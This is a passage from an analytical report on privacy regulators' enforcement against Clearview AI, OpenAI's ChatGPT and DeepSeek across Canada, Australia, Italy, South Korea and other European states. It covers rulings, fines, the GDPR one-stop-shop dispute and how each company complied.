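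Clearview then argued that if every province or country could apply its own law, companies would face competing sets of rules. The court relied on a 2023 securities fraud decision by Canada's Supreme Court, which had endorsed a regulator's view that overlapping jurisdiction is "a feature, not a flaw". Several authorities can each have a legitimate claim over one cross-border scheme. This is a good answer in Clearview's case, because the regulators all want roughly the same thing from it, but it would be less help to a company facing contradictory orders. The securities case also concerned Canadian provinces, which can enforce one another's orders far more easily than foreign countries can.

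### Can a company take public photos without consent?

Courts in British Columbia and Alberta both held that provincial law applies to Clearview but differed over publicly available data. British Columbia's statute lets companies collect personal information without consent if it comes from a publication available to the public, "including a magazine, book or newspaper". Clearview argued that this covers any public website, but Iyer upheld the commissioner's narrower reading. Publishers and authors create what appears in a newspaper, whereas social media users create their own content and, as the joint report noted, keep some control over it.

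The court also agreed with the commissioner that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for its collection and that its real purpose was commercial. Clearview described its purpose as law enforcement, but during the joint investigation it had argued that the police, not the company, were responsible for any harm to people they identified.

Justice Colin Feasby ruled on 8 May 2025 that Alberta's rules on public internet data violated Canada's constitutional right to freedom of expression. Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, called the ruling a "bombshell" and took it to mean that search engines may freely use the personal information people publish about themselves. BLG's *Alberta judgment opens the door to the legitimization of data scraping* (2025) describes it as a step towards legalising the collection of public web data to train AI models. But the ruling did not fully free Clearview. McCarthy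 Tétrault's *Court of King’s Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) notes that Feasby accepted some limits on collecting Albertans' images for facial recognition as proper.

The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. In British Columbia, Clearview used the constitution to argue for a generous reading of the statute, but the court held that the constitution can guide interpretation only where the text is ambiguous. In Alberta, Justice Feasby considered whether the rule was valid. Still, separate court challenges gave Clearview several chances to win after a single joint investigation, and its partial success in Alberta could benefit every company that collects public data there.

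Québec's order led to a ruling by the Court of Québec in 2025. Iyer cited that case only as a parallel challenge and did not rely on it. The Supreme Court of Canada could settle some of the differences between provinces. Clearview has asked it for permission to appeal the British Columbia judgment and filed its last reply on 1 June 2026, according to the court's docket in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*.

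### The Illinois measures

Clearview told the commissioner in British Columbia that it could not exclude the province's residents, but it had agreed to do something very similar for Illinois, where a biometric privacy law lets residents sue companies for damages. As an American company, Clearview could not easily ignore a court there. In the Illinois litigation, it agreed to take steps to stop acquiring the facial data of the state's residents and to keep customers from searching the data it already had.

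The British tribunals recorded that Clearview blocked searches of all photos whose location data placed them in Illinois. It also drew a "geofence" around the state, so that its software would not create face templates from new photos with Illinois location data. It decided not to create templates from photos on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or from web pages with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. According to the British judgment, these steps date from a settlement of 4 May 2022. But the commissioner in British Columbia had asked about them before his order of December 2021, so Clearview had probably offered them earlier in the litigation.

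The measures work only locally, and imperfectly. Clearview searched 3 billion of its images in January 2022 and estimated that only 2 percent carried location data, because social networks usually remove it when someone uploads a picture. Its chief executive had given a figure of 10 percent in 2020 without such a search. The filters also rely on where a picture comes from, which, as with the French order, is a poor guide to where the person in it lives.

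This supports Clearview's claim that it cannot remove a whole population, but does not explain why it could not apply the same imperfect filters to Vancouver. The First-tier Tribunal in Britain found as a fact that Clearview can identify and block images taken in particular locations if location data is available. Clearview told the Canadian commissioner that it could not take similar steps, but gave no reason.

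The commissioner had ordered Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting the faces of people in British Columbia without their consent and to delete those it already had. Clearview called this too vague to enforce, partly because he had not ordered the Illinois measures or said that they would be enough. Iyer answered that such wording is common in privacy orders and lets a regulator fit the remedy to what a company can do. Because Clearview had never explained why the Illinois measures would not work, the commissioner could reasonably require it to discuss the problem with him and satisfy him about what it could do. The court did not decide that those measures would be sufficient, or even that they would work in British Columbia.

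The ruling that the order is "enforceable" means that its terms are clear enough to be law, but it gives the province no new way to make a New York company obey. Unlike the French and Greek orders to erase everyone's data, this one would let Clearview comply without closing its database, so the company can't dismiss it as impossible. But it also protects people less, because most faces from British Columbia would probably remain in the database even if Clearview copied the Illinois measures exactly.

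### Australia wins and then stops

Australia's case also began with a joint investigation, which its privacy regulator and the ICO opened in July 2020. The two authorities then each decided under their own laws. In October 2021 the Australian commissioner found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. She ordered it to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to destroy those it had. She could not fine the company herself and would have had to ask a federal court for a penalty. The ICO, which had shared the same evidence, did fine Clearview seven months later.

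Clearview challenged the Australian commissioner's order in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In May 2023 the tribunal agreed that Australian law applied and that the company had collected sensitive information without consent, but it rejected some of the commissioner's other findings. Clearview dropped its challenge in August 2023, which left the original order in force. In Canada, Iyer later took the figure of 30 billion images from the tribunal's ruling to show the scale of Clearview's collection.

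A year later, Australia's new privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that her office would not pursue Clearview further. She noted that the company had already faced her office's investigation, regulators in at least three jurisdictions and a class action in the United States, and she did not think more action was warranted at that time. A small regulator can reasonably spend its budget on other cases, but the foreign proceedings she cited had not made Clearview delete its images of Australians' faces, and her decision removed the main pressure on the company to obey the Australian order.

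## What became of the European cases against ChatGPT?

OpenAI, unlike Clearview, changed its product when a European regulator intervened. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and within a month OpenAI had made changes that affected people well beyond Italy. Several European authorities opened cases over ChatGPT's launch, but only Italy's Garante imposed a fine, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

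### Italy's ban and its nine conditions

The Italian case began with a software bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The Garante's later fining decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), put those affected at 1.2 percent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including up to 440 people in Italy.

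The leak was small, but it led the Garante to examine the whole service. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante was concerned that OpenAI did not properly explain what it did with personal data, had no legal basis for using the data to train its models, produced false statements about people, and did not check users' ages although its own terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI suspended access in Italy (PPC Land, 2026).

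OpenAI had a commercial reason to negotiate. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy that March, and the company had started selling subscriptions the month before. Its managers met the Garante on 5 April, and in letters on the next two days they offered changes and asked the regulator to end the ban, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). That order suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions.

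OpenAI had to meet seven of the nine conditions by 30 April. It had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to users before they registered. It had to give people in Italy ways to object to this use of their data and to have false information corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. It had to base training on consent or legitimate interests instead of its contract with users. It also had to ask users their age. By 15 May, it had to run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance with the Garante, and by the end of September it had to have a proper age verification system.

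Several conditions protected people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 percent of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources, mainly the web, so the data could include information about almost anyone in Italy with an online presence.

ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that the website now had a page for users and non-users about the personal data used in training.

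### Which changes applied outside Italy?

When ChatGPT returned, the Garante, quoted by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, said that OpenAI had given people in Europe and "in some cases" outside it more information and easier ways to exercise their rights. OpenAI went further than it had to, because most of the conditions covered only people connecting from Italy.

| Change | Whom the Garante's order covered | Where OpenAI applied it |
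|---|---|---|
| Notice about training on personal data | Users and non-users | On its public website, for readers everywhere |
| Form to object to training or ask for deletion | People connecting from Italy | Europe |
| Setting to keep one's chats out of training | Users connecting from Italy | Apparently everywhere |
| Question about age at registration or next login | Users connecting from Italy | Italy; wider use unclear |
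| Age verification by an outside company | Children using the service in Italy | Italy only |

The objection form is the clearest case of a national order with a wider effect. The Garante had authority only over Italian territory, but OpenAI opened the form to all European users. This made sense because the same law applied across the EU, and a form for Italians alone would have invited other authorities to demand their own. The evidence of a regulator's influence is also more direct here than for most other changes in these cases. OpenAI conceded at its hearing that non-users at first had no way to opt out and that it introduced one after the Garante intervened.

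The chat history setting is weaker evidence. In the same weeks OpenAI added a setting that turned off chat history and kept new conversations out of training, and VPNOverview (2023) mentioned no limit by country. But users had been able to opt out of training through customer support since the launch in November 2022, according to OpenAI, and through an online form since February 2023. The Garante at most made OpenAI offer an easier way to opt out.

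Age verification, by contrast, remained local, and OpenAI's own risk assessment described the system as being for users in Italy alone. OpenAI hired the company Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, read it from an identity document, or request authorisation for a tiny temporary payment on the user's credit card. Yoti told OpenAI only whether the user had passed. OpenAI had told the Garante that Europe had no common position on age checks, and without one it had little reason to impose them on users in other countries. The simpler question about age was also less strict than the order, which called for excluding everyone under 18. OpenAI admitted teenagers from the age of 13 if they confirmed that a parent had agreed.

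None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain a model. But OpenAI told the Garante that when it accepts a deletion request, it keeps the person's data out of ChatGPT's answers and the training of future models. Users in different countries share the same models, so a European's successful request probably changes what people elsewhere can learn about that person from ChatGPT.

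One authority acting alone got results across Europe in a few weeks because it controlled access to a market that OpenAI wanted, whereas Clearview said it had no European customers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. That seems too strong, because OpenAI and its outside lawyers had started work on a data protection assessment in January 2023, before the leak and the ban.

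### The other inquiries and the task force

The authorities of Spain, Poland, France and several German states soon followed Italy, opening inquiries into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. France's CNIL had received at least five complaints. Poland's authority acted on a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about false biographical details that ChatGPT had generated. A year later, noyb filed a complaint in Austria, also about accuracy.

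OpenAI told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer requests from many data protection authorities in a very short time. The Garante did not accept this as an excuse, reasoning that a company that offers a service worldwide is responsible for having enough staff to run it lawfully.

The EDPB discussed Italy's action in April 2023 and set up a task force on ChatGPT. This gave the authorities a place to coordinate, but each kept its own case. In its May 2024 report, the task force gave only "preliminary views" and said the investigations were still going on.

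By then OpenAI had a lead authority in Ireland. The task force acknowledged in a footnote to its report that authorities should transfer pending proceedings there if the breaches were of a "continuing or continuous nature". Cross-Border Data Forum suspects that this absorbed or froze several national investigations. Soon after Italy announced its fine, an official in another EU country said their authority's decision on OpenAI was ready and would come out shortly, but it never did. By March 2026 no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on the launch period.

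### The Irish subsidiary and the Italian fine

OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the Italian ban. It said it had been preparing this before the leak. The ban therefore cannot have caused the founding, although Cross-Border Data Forum counts the company's European presence among the results of regulatory pressure. The ban may have hastened what came later.

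A registered company is not automatically an establishment under the GDPR. Ireland's authority, the DPC, formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, almost eleven months after it was founded. The subsidiary also became the contracting company for European users that day. The Garante had sent OpenAI its formal charges 20 days earlier, on 26 January.

The Garante went on with the case. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and it announced the decision on 20 December. The fine had three parts:

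- €9 million for launching ChatGPT without having identified a legal basis for training, without adequate privacy information and without age checks
- €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante
- €5.68 million for disobeying the order to run an information campaign

OpenAI disputed that the GDPR applied to it when ChatGPT came out. It said that it had released a free research preview and that the law began to apply only once people in the EU discovered and used the service. The Garante answered that the developer's intention to offer a service determines whether the law applies. OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world, including the EU, so the law applied from the first day. The company should have been able to show its legal basis for using people's data by that day, but the first draft of its assessment dated from February 2023.

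OpenAI had reported the leak within the 72 hours the law allows, but only to the Irish authority, which it expected to inform the others. OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time and had not yet founded its subsidiary there. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents were affected.

The campaign cost OpenAI far more than the leak that had started the case. The company had bought space in two national newspapers, arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and offered to make an educational video with the Garante, but it had not agreed the content with the regulator beforehand. The Garante objected strongly and considered the television and radio messages that OpenAI then proposed too modest to reach the public. OpenAI called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time. The Garante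 now ordered a new six-month campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet.

Under Italian law OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for all €15 million, which it did in May. Because of the guarantee, Italy could have collected the fine if the Garante had won, which it could never do with its fine against Clearview.

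### How the Garante divided the case

The Garante recognised that Ireland had become the lead authority. It kept the breaches that it regarded as finished before 15 February 2024 and sent Ireland's DPC its files on those that might still be going on. These included the questions of false statements about people and whether legitimate interests can justify training at all.

The Garante's reasoning is clearest in its treatment of OpenAI's failure to report the leak. It considered that violation complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour reporting deadline passed. Nothing OpenAI did later could prolong the violation, and on that date Italy was one of the countries with authority over the company.

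Other breaches were harder to classify as completed or continuing. The Garante treated the poor privacy information as a breach completed on launch day, 30 November 2022. But when it set the fine, it described the breaches as lasting until its own ban four months later. Even if they lasted that long, they ended before OpenAI had its Irish establishment, so the Garante could still call them finished. But under the definition it had borrowed from the European Court of Human Rights, an omission that lasts for some time is a continuing breach. The Garante was therefore not quite consistent in applying the distinction it used to divide the breaches.

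### How the Court of Rome reasoned

Judge Damiana Colla annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026, and the full reasoning became public on 28 May. Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepts one of OpenAI's ten grounds, the one on competence, and leaves the other nine undecided. The court therefore did not rule on the legality of ChatGPT's launch or the size of the fine.

Colla started from the one-stop shop in Article 56 of the GDPR. The law has no express rule for a company that acquires an establishment while a case is under way, so she relied on Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is not binding legislation, but she regarded it as an authoritative guide for courts and regulators.

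Under the opinion, "any" pending proceeding passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but had not reached a final decision by 15 February. It should therefore have sent everything to Dublin at once, and its November decision came too late.

The Garante had argued that the opinion covers only continuing or repeated breaches, citing a paragraph that describes the questions at issue as "mainly" about such breaches. Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". A breach that goes on for years is more likely to overlap with a company's move, but a proceeding about a finished breach can also be pending when the company moves.

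She also saw practical problems with the Garante's approach. Lawyers often disagree about whether a breach has ended, whereas a final decision has a clear date, so nobody could be sure which authority was in charge. A court would have to examine the substance of a case to decide whether the regulator had been competent to take it, although competence should be settled first. Several authorities could also end up with parts of one case, as happened when the Garante kept some of the alleged breaches and sent others to Ireland.

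The Garante's other main argument was that the rules in force at the time of a breach should determine who may punish it. Colla answered that the rules had not changed, because the GDPR applied throughout. Only OpenAI's place of establishment had changed, and the EDPB's opinion dealt with that kind of change.

She then considered the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop shop. It may do so if a case affects people only in its own country, if it must take urgent provisional measures, or if the lead authority declines the case. None applied to a final fine over a service used across Europe. She also pointed out that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

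One of her supporting points is weak. She cited two rulings of Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, in which the Garante's power depended on a company or stable organisation in Italy, and noted that OpenAI had neither. But OpenAI also had neither in January 2024, when by her own account the Garante could lawfully open proceedings. In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm is more persuaded and treats the judgment as consistent with those rulings.

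The court released OpenAI's guarantee and let each side bear its own legal costs because the questions were new.

### Can any authority still punish a finished breach?

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga object that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. They doubt that a lead authority's role extends to conduct that ended before the company had an establishment in that authority's country. If the role does not extend that far, nobody can punish OpenAI for such conduct.

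Christakis and Monga's best example is the unreported leak, which PPC Land (2026) describes in its account of their full article. OpenAI's duty to report expired on 23 March 2023, and it founded the Irish company the next day. Ireland then had no more connection to the breach than any other country with affected users. Christakis and Monga expect a "negative conflict of competence", in which each authority lacks the power to act. They also criticise the judge for dropping the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it. This criticism is only partly fair, because although she never asked which of OpenAI's breaches were finished, she gave reasons for not letting competence depend on the answer.

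The strongest evidence for the Garante's reading may be the footnote in the task force's report, which the judgment does not address. The task force brought together the authorities that had to apply the opinion, and it too described the duty to transfer cases in terms of continuing breaches. This shows that the Garante did not invent the distinction for its own convenience, though it does not prove that finished breaches stay with the first authority.

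There are still good arguments for the court's reading. The opinion's rule on new establishments covers any pending proceeding and makes no exception for breaches that have already ended. According to Woods (2021), an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, had also backed the opinion's view that Article 56 takes priority over each authority's general power on its own territory. That was in an earlier dispute between Belgium's authority and Facebook, which did not settle the present question because Facebook already had its Irish establishment.

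The EDPB chose the final decision as the cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself in charge. A defender of the judgment can reply that this purpose makes sense only if the new lead authority receives the whole case, including the power to punish conduct that has already ended. The EDPB's opinion also lets the new authority use the evidence that the first one gathered. ADVANT Nctm reads the judgment this way and presumes that the DPC will now deal with the alleged breaches. On this view, the company answers for its conduct once instead of up to 30 times.

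An EDPB opinion cannot give Ireland a power that the GDPR does not contain, which weakens this defence. Colla did not need to decide whether Ireland has that power, and the DPC was not a party to the case. She gave good reasons for stopping the Garante, but her reading leaves a gap if Ireland lacks the power, and no court has decided whether it does. Christakis and Monga want the Court of Justice to settle the question, which seems the only way to get an answer for the whole EU.

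### A subsidiary one month before the fine

The disagreement matters most for a company that can choose when to move. Suppose an American developer without an EU office releases a chatbot in January. In February it leaks users' data and does not report the leak. It also trains its models on Europeans' data without a valid legal basis, and continues to do so. France's authority investigates and plans to fine it on 1 December for both breaches. On 1 November the DPC recognises the developer's new subsidiary in Dublin as its only EU establishment.

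Under the Rome judgment, the French authority must send its whole file to the Irish authority, and any fine it imposed in December would be void. The same rule applies to every other EU authority with an open case. If the Irish authority can punish both breaches, the developer has gained time and a regulator of its own choosing, but it can still be penalised. The French authority could still object if the Irish draft decision were too lenient.

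If Christakis and Monga are right about Ireland's powers, Ireland could act on the training, which is still going on, but neither country could punish the unreported leak. The developer would have escaped that part of the fine by opening an office after the breach. Under the Garante's approach, France could still fine it for the leak in December and would send only the training issue to Dublin.

If the French authority had issued its fine on 31 October, the new subsidiary would not have affected the authority's competence. A company under investigation usually knows roughly when a decision is coming, because the regulator has to send it the charges and hear its defence. OpenAI had more than nine months between the Italian charges and the fine. Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, and conclude that one recognised subsidiary could block every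 pending European fine against it.

This tactic has limits. The establishment has to be real, and OpenAI took almost eleven months to go from registration to recognition, so a company that waits until it expects a fine may start too late. Moving also brings staff and assets within the lead authority's reach. The judgment does not undo measures that an authority took before the move. OpenAI challenged only the decision of November 2024, so the case in Rome did not concern the 2023 ban or the conditions for lifting it.

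This gives national regulators a strong reason to act early. The Garante got its product changes with an emergency order ten days after the leak, when it clearly had jurisdiction. It lost its fine because it took another nineteen months to decide. Other authorities that want to punish a developer without an EU office now have to finish their cases before it opens one, and they cannot know when that will be.

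### Has Italy appealed, and has Ireland acted?

The Garante could have appealed to the Court of Cassation, and in June 2026 PPC Land described that route as still open. No appeal has become public since. On 21 November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment. A missing entry does not rule out an appeal, but after eight months it makes one less likely. The judgment is still a first-instance ruling by a single judge, and courts elsewhere in the EU are free to disagree with it.

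No Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch has become public, although the country's Data Protection Commission has been OpenAI's lead authority since February 2024 and has received files from several countries. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

The DPC has changed what AI developers do without fining them. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of European posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In both cases the training was planned or under way, so the regulator could still ask for changes. For the unreported leak of March 2023 there is nothing left to change, so a penalty is the only remedy,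 and it is unclear whether Ireland has the power to impose one.

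## Why did DeepSeek satisfy South Korea's regulator but not Italy's?

In late January 2025, the privacy regulators of Italy and South Korea sent DeepSeek questions about its chatbot. The company had no representative in either country. Italy's Garante banned the service within two days. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) persuaded DeepSeek to suspend downloads and correct several faults, and the app returned to Korean stores after about ten weeks.

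### Two days in Italy

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing on 28 January. It asked what personal data they collected, for what purposes, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to the Garante's *IA* (2025). It also asked what data they had used to train the model. The companies had 20 days to answer, QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported.

DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante checked on 30 January and found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked and people who already had accounts could log in. The regulator concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR therefore applied.

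The ban followed the same day. Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) finds that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, had published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, had not explained its legal basis for each use of data, and had no EU representative. It also treats storing data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The order barred DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect and no end date. It was addressed only to DeepSeek and did not require internet providers to block the website.

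Italy's order set no conditions for lifting the ban. Talks could have produced them, as they did with ChatGPT, but no talks with DeepSeek have become public.

### Ten weeks in South Korea

The PIPC sent its questions to DeepSeek's headquarters by email on 31 January. It also sought the company's cooperation through diplomatic channels and worked with other countries' privacy authorities, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. Meanwhile it analysed the app and found that user data was going to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

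The regulator expected the repairs to take a while and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app until they were done. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February, though existing users kept their access. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had acknowledged shortcomings to the PIPC.

Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, said he knew of no other country where DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service, and that in Italy the authorities had stopped it (Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*). The two cases were more alike than Nam suggested, because DeepSeek had told the Garante that it removed its Italian app before the ban. But DeepSeek did this in Italy to show that it was not in the market, whereas in South Korea it suspended its service so that it would be allowed to stay.

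On 24 April, the PIPC published its finding that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their consent. The data included everything users typed into the chatbot, which DeepSeek sent to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the cloud service to improve security and the interface, but the PIPC saw no need to send whole prompts for that. DeepSeek had also written in its privacy policy that it recorded users' keystroke patterns. The company replied that it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data anywhere.

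By then, DeepSeek had corrected much of this. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the company began on 17 March to let users keep their prompts out of training, submitted a new privacy policy on 28 March and stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April. It also added an age check and fixed several security flaws.

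The PIPC then made seven recommendations, listed in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. Three were "correction recommendations" for clear breaches, which told DeepSeek to find a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts already sent to Volcano, and publish the privacy policy in Korean. The other four, where the breach was less clear, covered children's data, security, the PIPC's guidelines for AI services, and a domestic representative. A company may refuse a correction recommendation, but one accepted within ten days becomes equivalent to a binding order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done.

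The app returned on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance as partial. A PIPC official said nobody had yet verified the deletion of the prompts.

| Issue | Italy's objection | DeepSeek's response in Europe | South Korea's objection | DeepSeek's response in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | English only, incomplete | Section for European users, 14 February 2025 | Chinese and English only, incomplete | Korean version |
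| Training on prompts | Asked about training data, made no finding | Right to opt out in the current policy | No way to opt out | Opt-out from 17 March 2025 |
| Data in China | Storage there breaches security rules | Disclosed the storage but did not end it | Transfers without notice or consent | Disclosed the transfers, stopped sending prompts to Volcano |
| Children | Not in the order | No response to Italy on this point | No age check | Age check added |
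| Representative | None | Appointed 28 May 2025, after a Greek order | None | Local contact named in February 2025 |
| Outcome | Ban | Website and app still available in other EU countries | Suspension of downloads | Downloads resumed 28 April 2025 |

Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek's European policy does not clearly provide an opt-out, but elsewhere Christakis quotes the same version of the policy as granting a right to opt out. He adds that regulators may struggle to check whether DeepSeek honours that right.

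The Korean settlement has held, though not perfectly. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but the occasion for the entry was a competition for good administrative practice, so it is weak evidence on whether DeepSeek deleted the prompts. In September 2026 the PIPC again told DeepSeek to improve, because it had answered Korean users' privacy questions in Chinese (NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026)). By then DeepSeek was one of several ordinary offenders, as the regulator also criticised OpenAI and Nike at the same meeting for how their Korean representatives handled complaints.

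### Was it fear of penalties?

Christakis and Raj put the difference down to credible penalties, rules that make foreign companies accountable locally, and the value of the Korean market.

The PIPC had a reputation for toughness, but both regulators had recently taken strong action over AI. In January 2025, in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, the PIPC ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, which IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, counts among its most striking steps. The Garante had announced its fine against OpenAI only a month before it wrote to DeepSeek. South Korea's fines of up to 10 percent of revenue began only in September 2026 (안 and 최, 2026, *개보위원장 "개인신용정보 유출에 무거운 책임감"*), long after DeepSeek had complied. Both regulators would also have had trouble collecting fines from a company in Hangzhou.

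The difference in accountability rules explains even less. South Korea tightened its law in April 2025 so that a foreign company with a Korean business unit must name that unit as its representative, whereas the GDPR lets a company hire an outside firm. But DeepSeek had already named a local contact in February and made most of its corrections in March. The new rule would also apply only if DeepSeek had a Korean unit, and nothing in the PIPC's findings suggests that it did.

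Direct evidence supports the market explanation. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said in March 2025 that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"* (2025). In Italy, the company said it had no plans to enter the market. DeepSeek's work to comply in Korea is stronger evidence than its statement about the market, since a company would naturally flatter a regulator whose approval it needs.

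The number of regulators may matter more than market size. Market size alone cannot explain why DeepSeek tried harder in South Korea, because the EU is a far larger market. Satisfying the PIPC could win back the whole South Korean market, while satisfying the Garante would have won back only Italy, because DeepSeek had no lead authority in the EU. If this is right, parallel enforcement weakened DeepSeek's incentive to settle with any one European authority.

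The two regulators also wanted different things. South Korea let DeepSeek keep sending data to China as long as it had a legal basis and told users about it. In its relaunch policy, DeepSeek named four foreign recipients, three of them in China, and said that users could refuse. The Italian order treated storage in China as a breach in itself. DeepSeek could rewrite a privacy policy in weeks, but to remove this objection it would have had to move its European data elsewhere or convince the Garante that the data was safe in China. Christakis finds that it has taken no meaningful step to address the objection. Christakis and Raj's comparison gives too little weight to this difference in demands. South Korea obtained more partly because DeepSeek could meet its demands without changing where its service runs.

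Timing may also have helped. Italy's Garante was the first regulator to question DeepSeek, possibly before the company had a legal strategy. DeepSeek, which reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, replied within a day of receiving the questions. By mid-February it had changed its behavior in both Europe and South Korea. It published a section for European users on 14 February and suspended its Korean downloads the next day.

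A gentler approach from the Garante might not have worked better. DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied even before the ban, and OpenAI negotiated successfully after an equally abrupt one. It is also unclear how unusual DeepSeek's conduct in South Korea was. Companies had carried out, or submitted plans to carry out, 103 of the PIPC's 108 corrective measures due in the first half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). Many of those companies, however, probably have offices in the country and therefore less choice about complying.

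Two cases are too few to separate all these causes. The market and the difference in demands fit the dates best. Fear of penalties is possible, but little specific evidence supports it.

### What the other European authorities achieved

Most of the other European authorities had published little about DeepSeek by January 2026, when Christakis and Raj reviewed their cases.

| Country | Action | Published result by January 2026 |
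|---|---|---|
| Italy | Questions, then investigation | Ban |
| Greece | Investigation from 6 February 2025 | Order to appoint an EU representative, obeyed |
| Germany | Coordinated inquiry by several state authorities | Berlin's notices to Apple and Google |
| Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Lithuania | Inquiries or public statements | Warnings to users |
| France, Ireland, Croatia | Questions to DeepSeek | None |
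| Belgium, Spain, Portugal | Complaints from consumer groups | None |

The warnings told people not to enter confidential information, and Lithuania's authority suggested not using the app at all. The Dutch authority added that users might send other people's data to China without their knowledge. A warning works without DeepSeek's cooperation, but it leaves users to protect themselves and does not help people whose data someone else has uploaded.

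Greece had more success with a narrow order. On 21 May 2025 its authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. A week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the Greek authority closed that part of its case the next day. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators should concentrate on duties where the breach is obvious and the remedy specific. This is sensible advice for getting a quick result, but DeepSeek could easily comply with this order by hiring a firm to receive letters, without changing its product.

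The Garante can still fine a company that appoints its EU representative late. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American operator of the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for failings that included a late appointment, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The Garante has announced no fine against DeepSeek, although the 2025 order left open the possibility of one.

### Berlin turns to Apple and Google

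On 6 May 2025, Berlin's privacy commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content. She had coordinated the step with three other German state authorities and informed the federal agency that oversees the act in Germany.

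Article 16 lets anyone report content to a company that hosts it. The host must examine the report and decide what to do, but the report is not an order, even if it comes from a regulator. Apple and Google decided to keep the app in their German stores.

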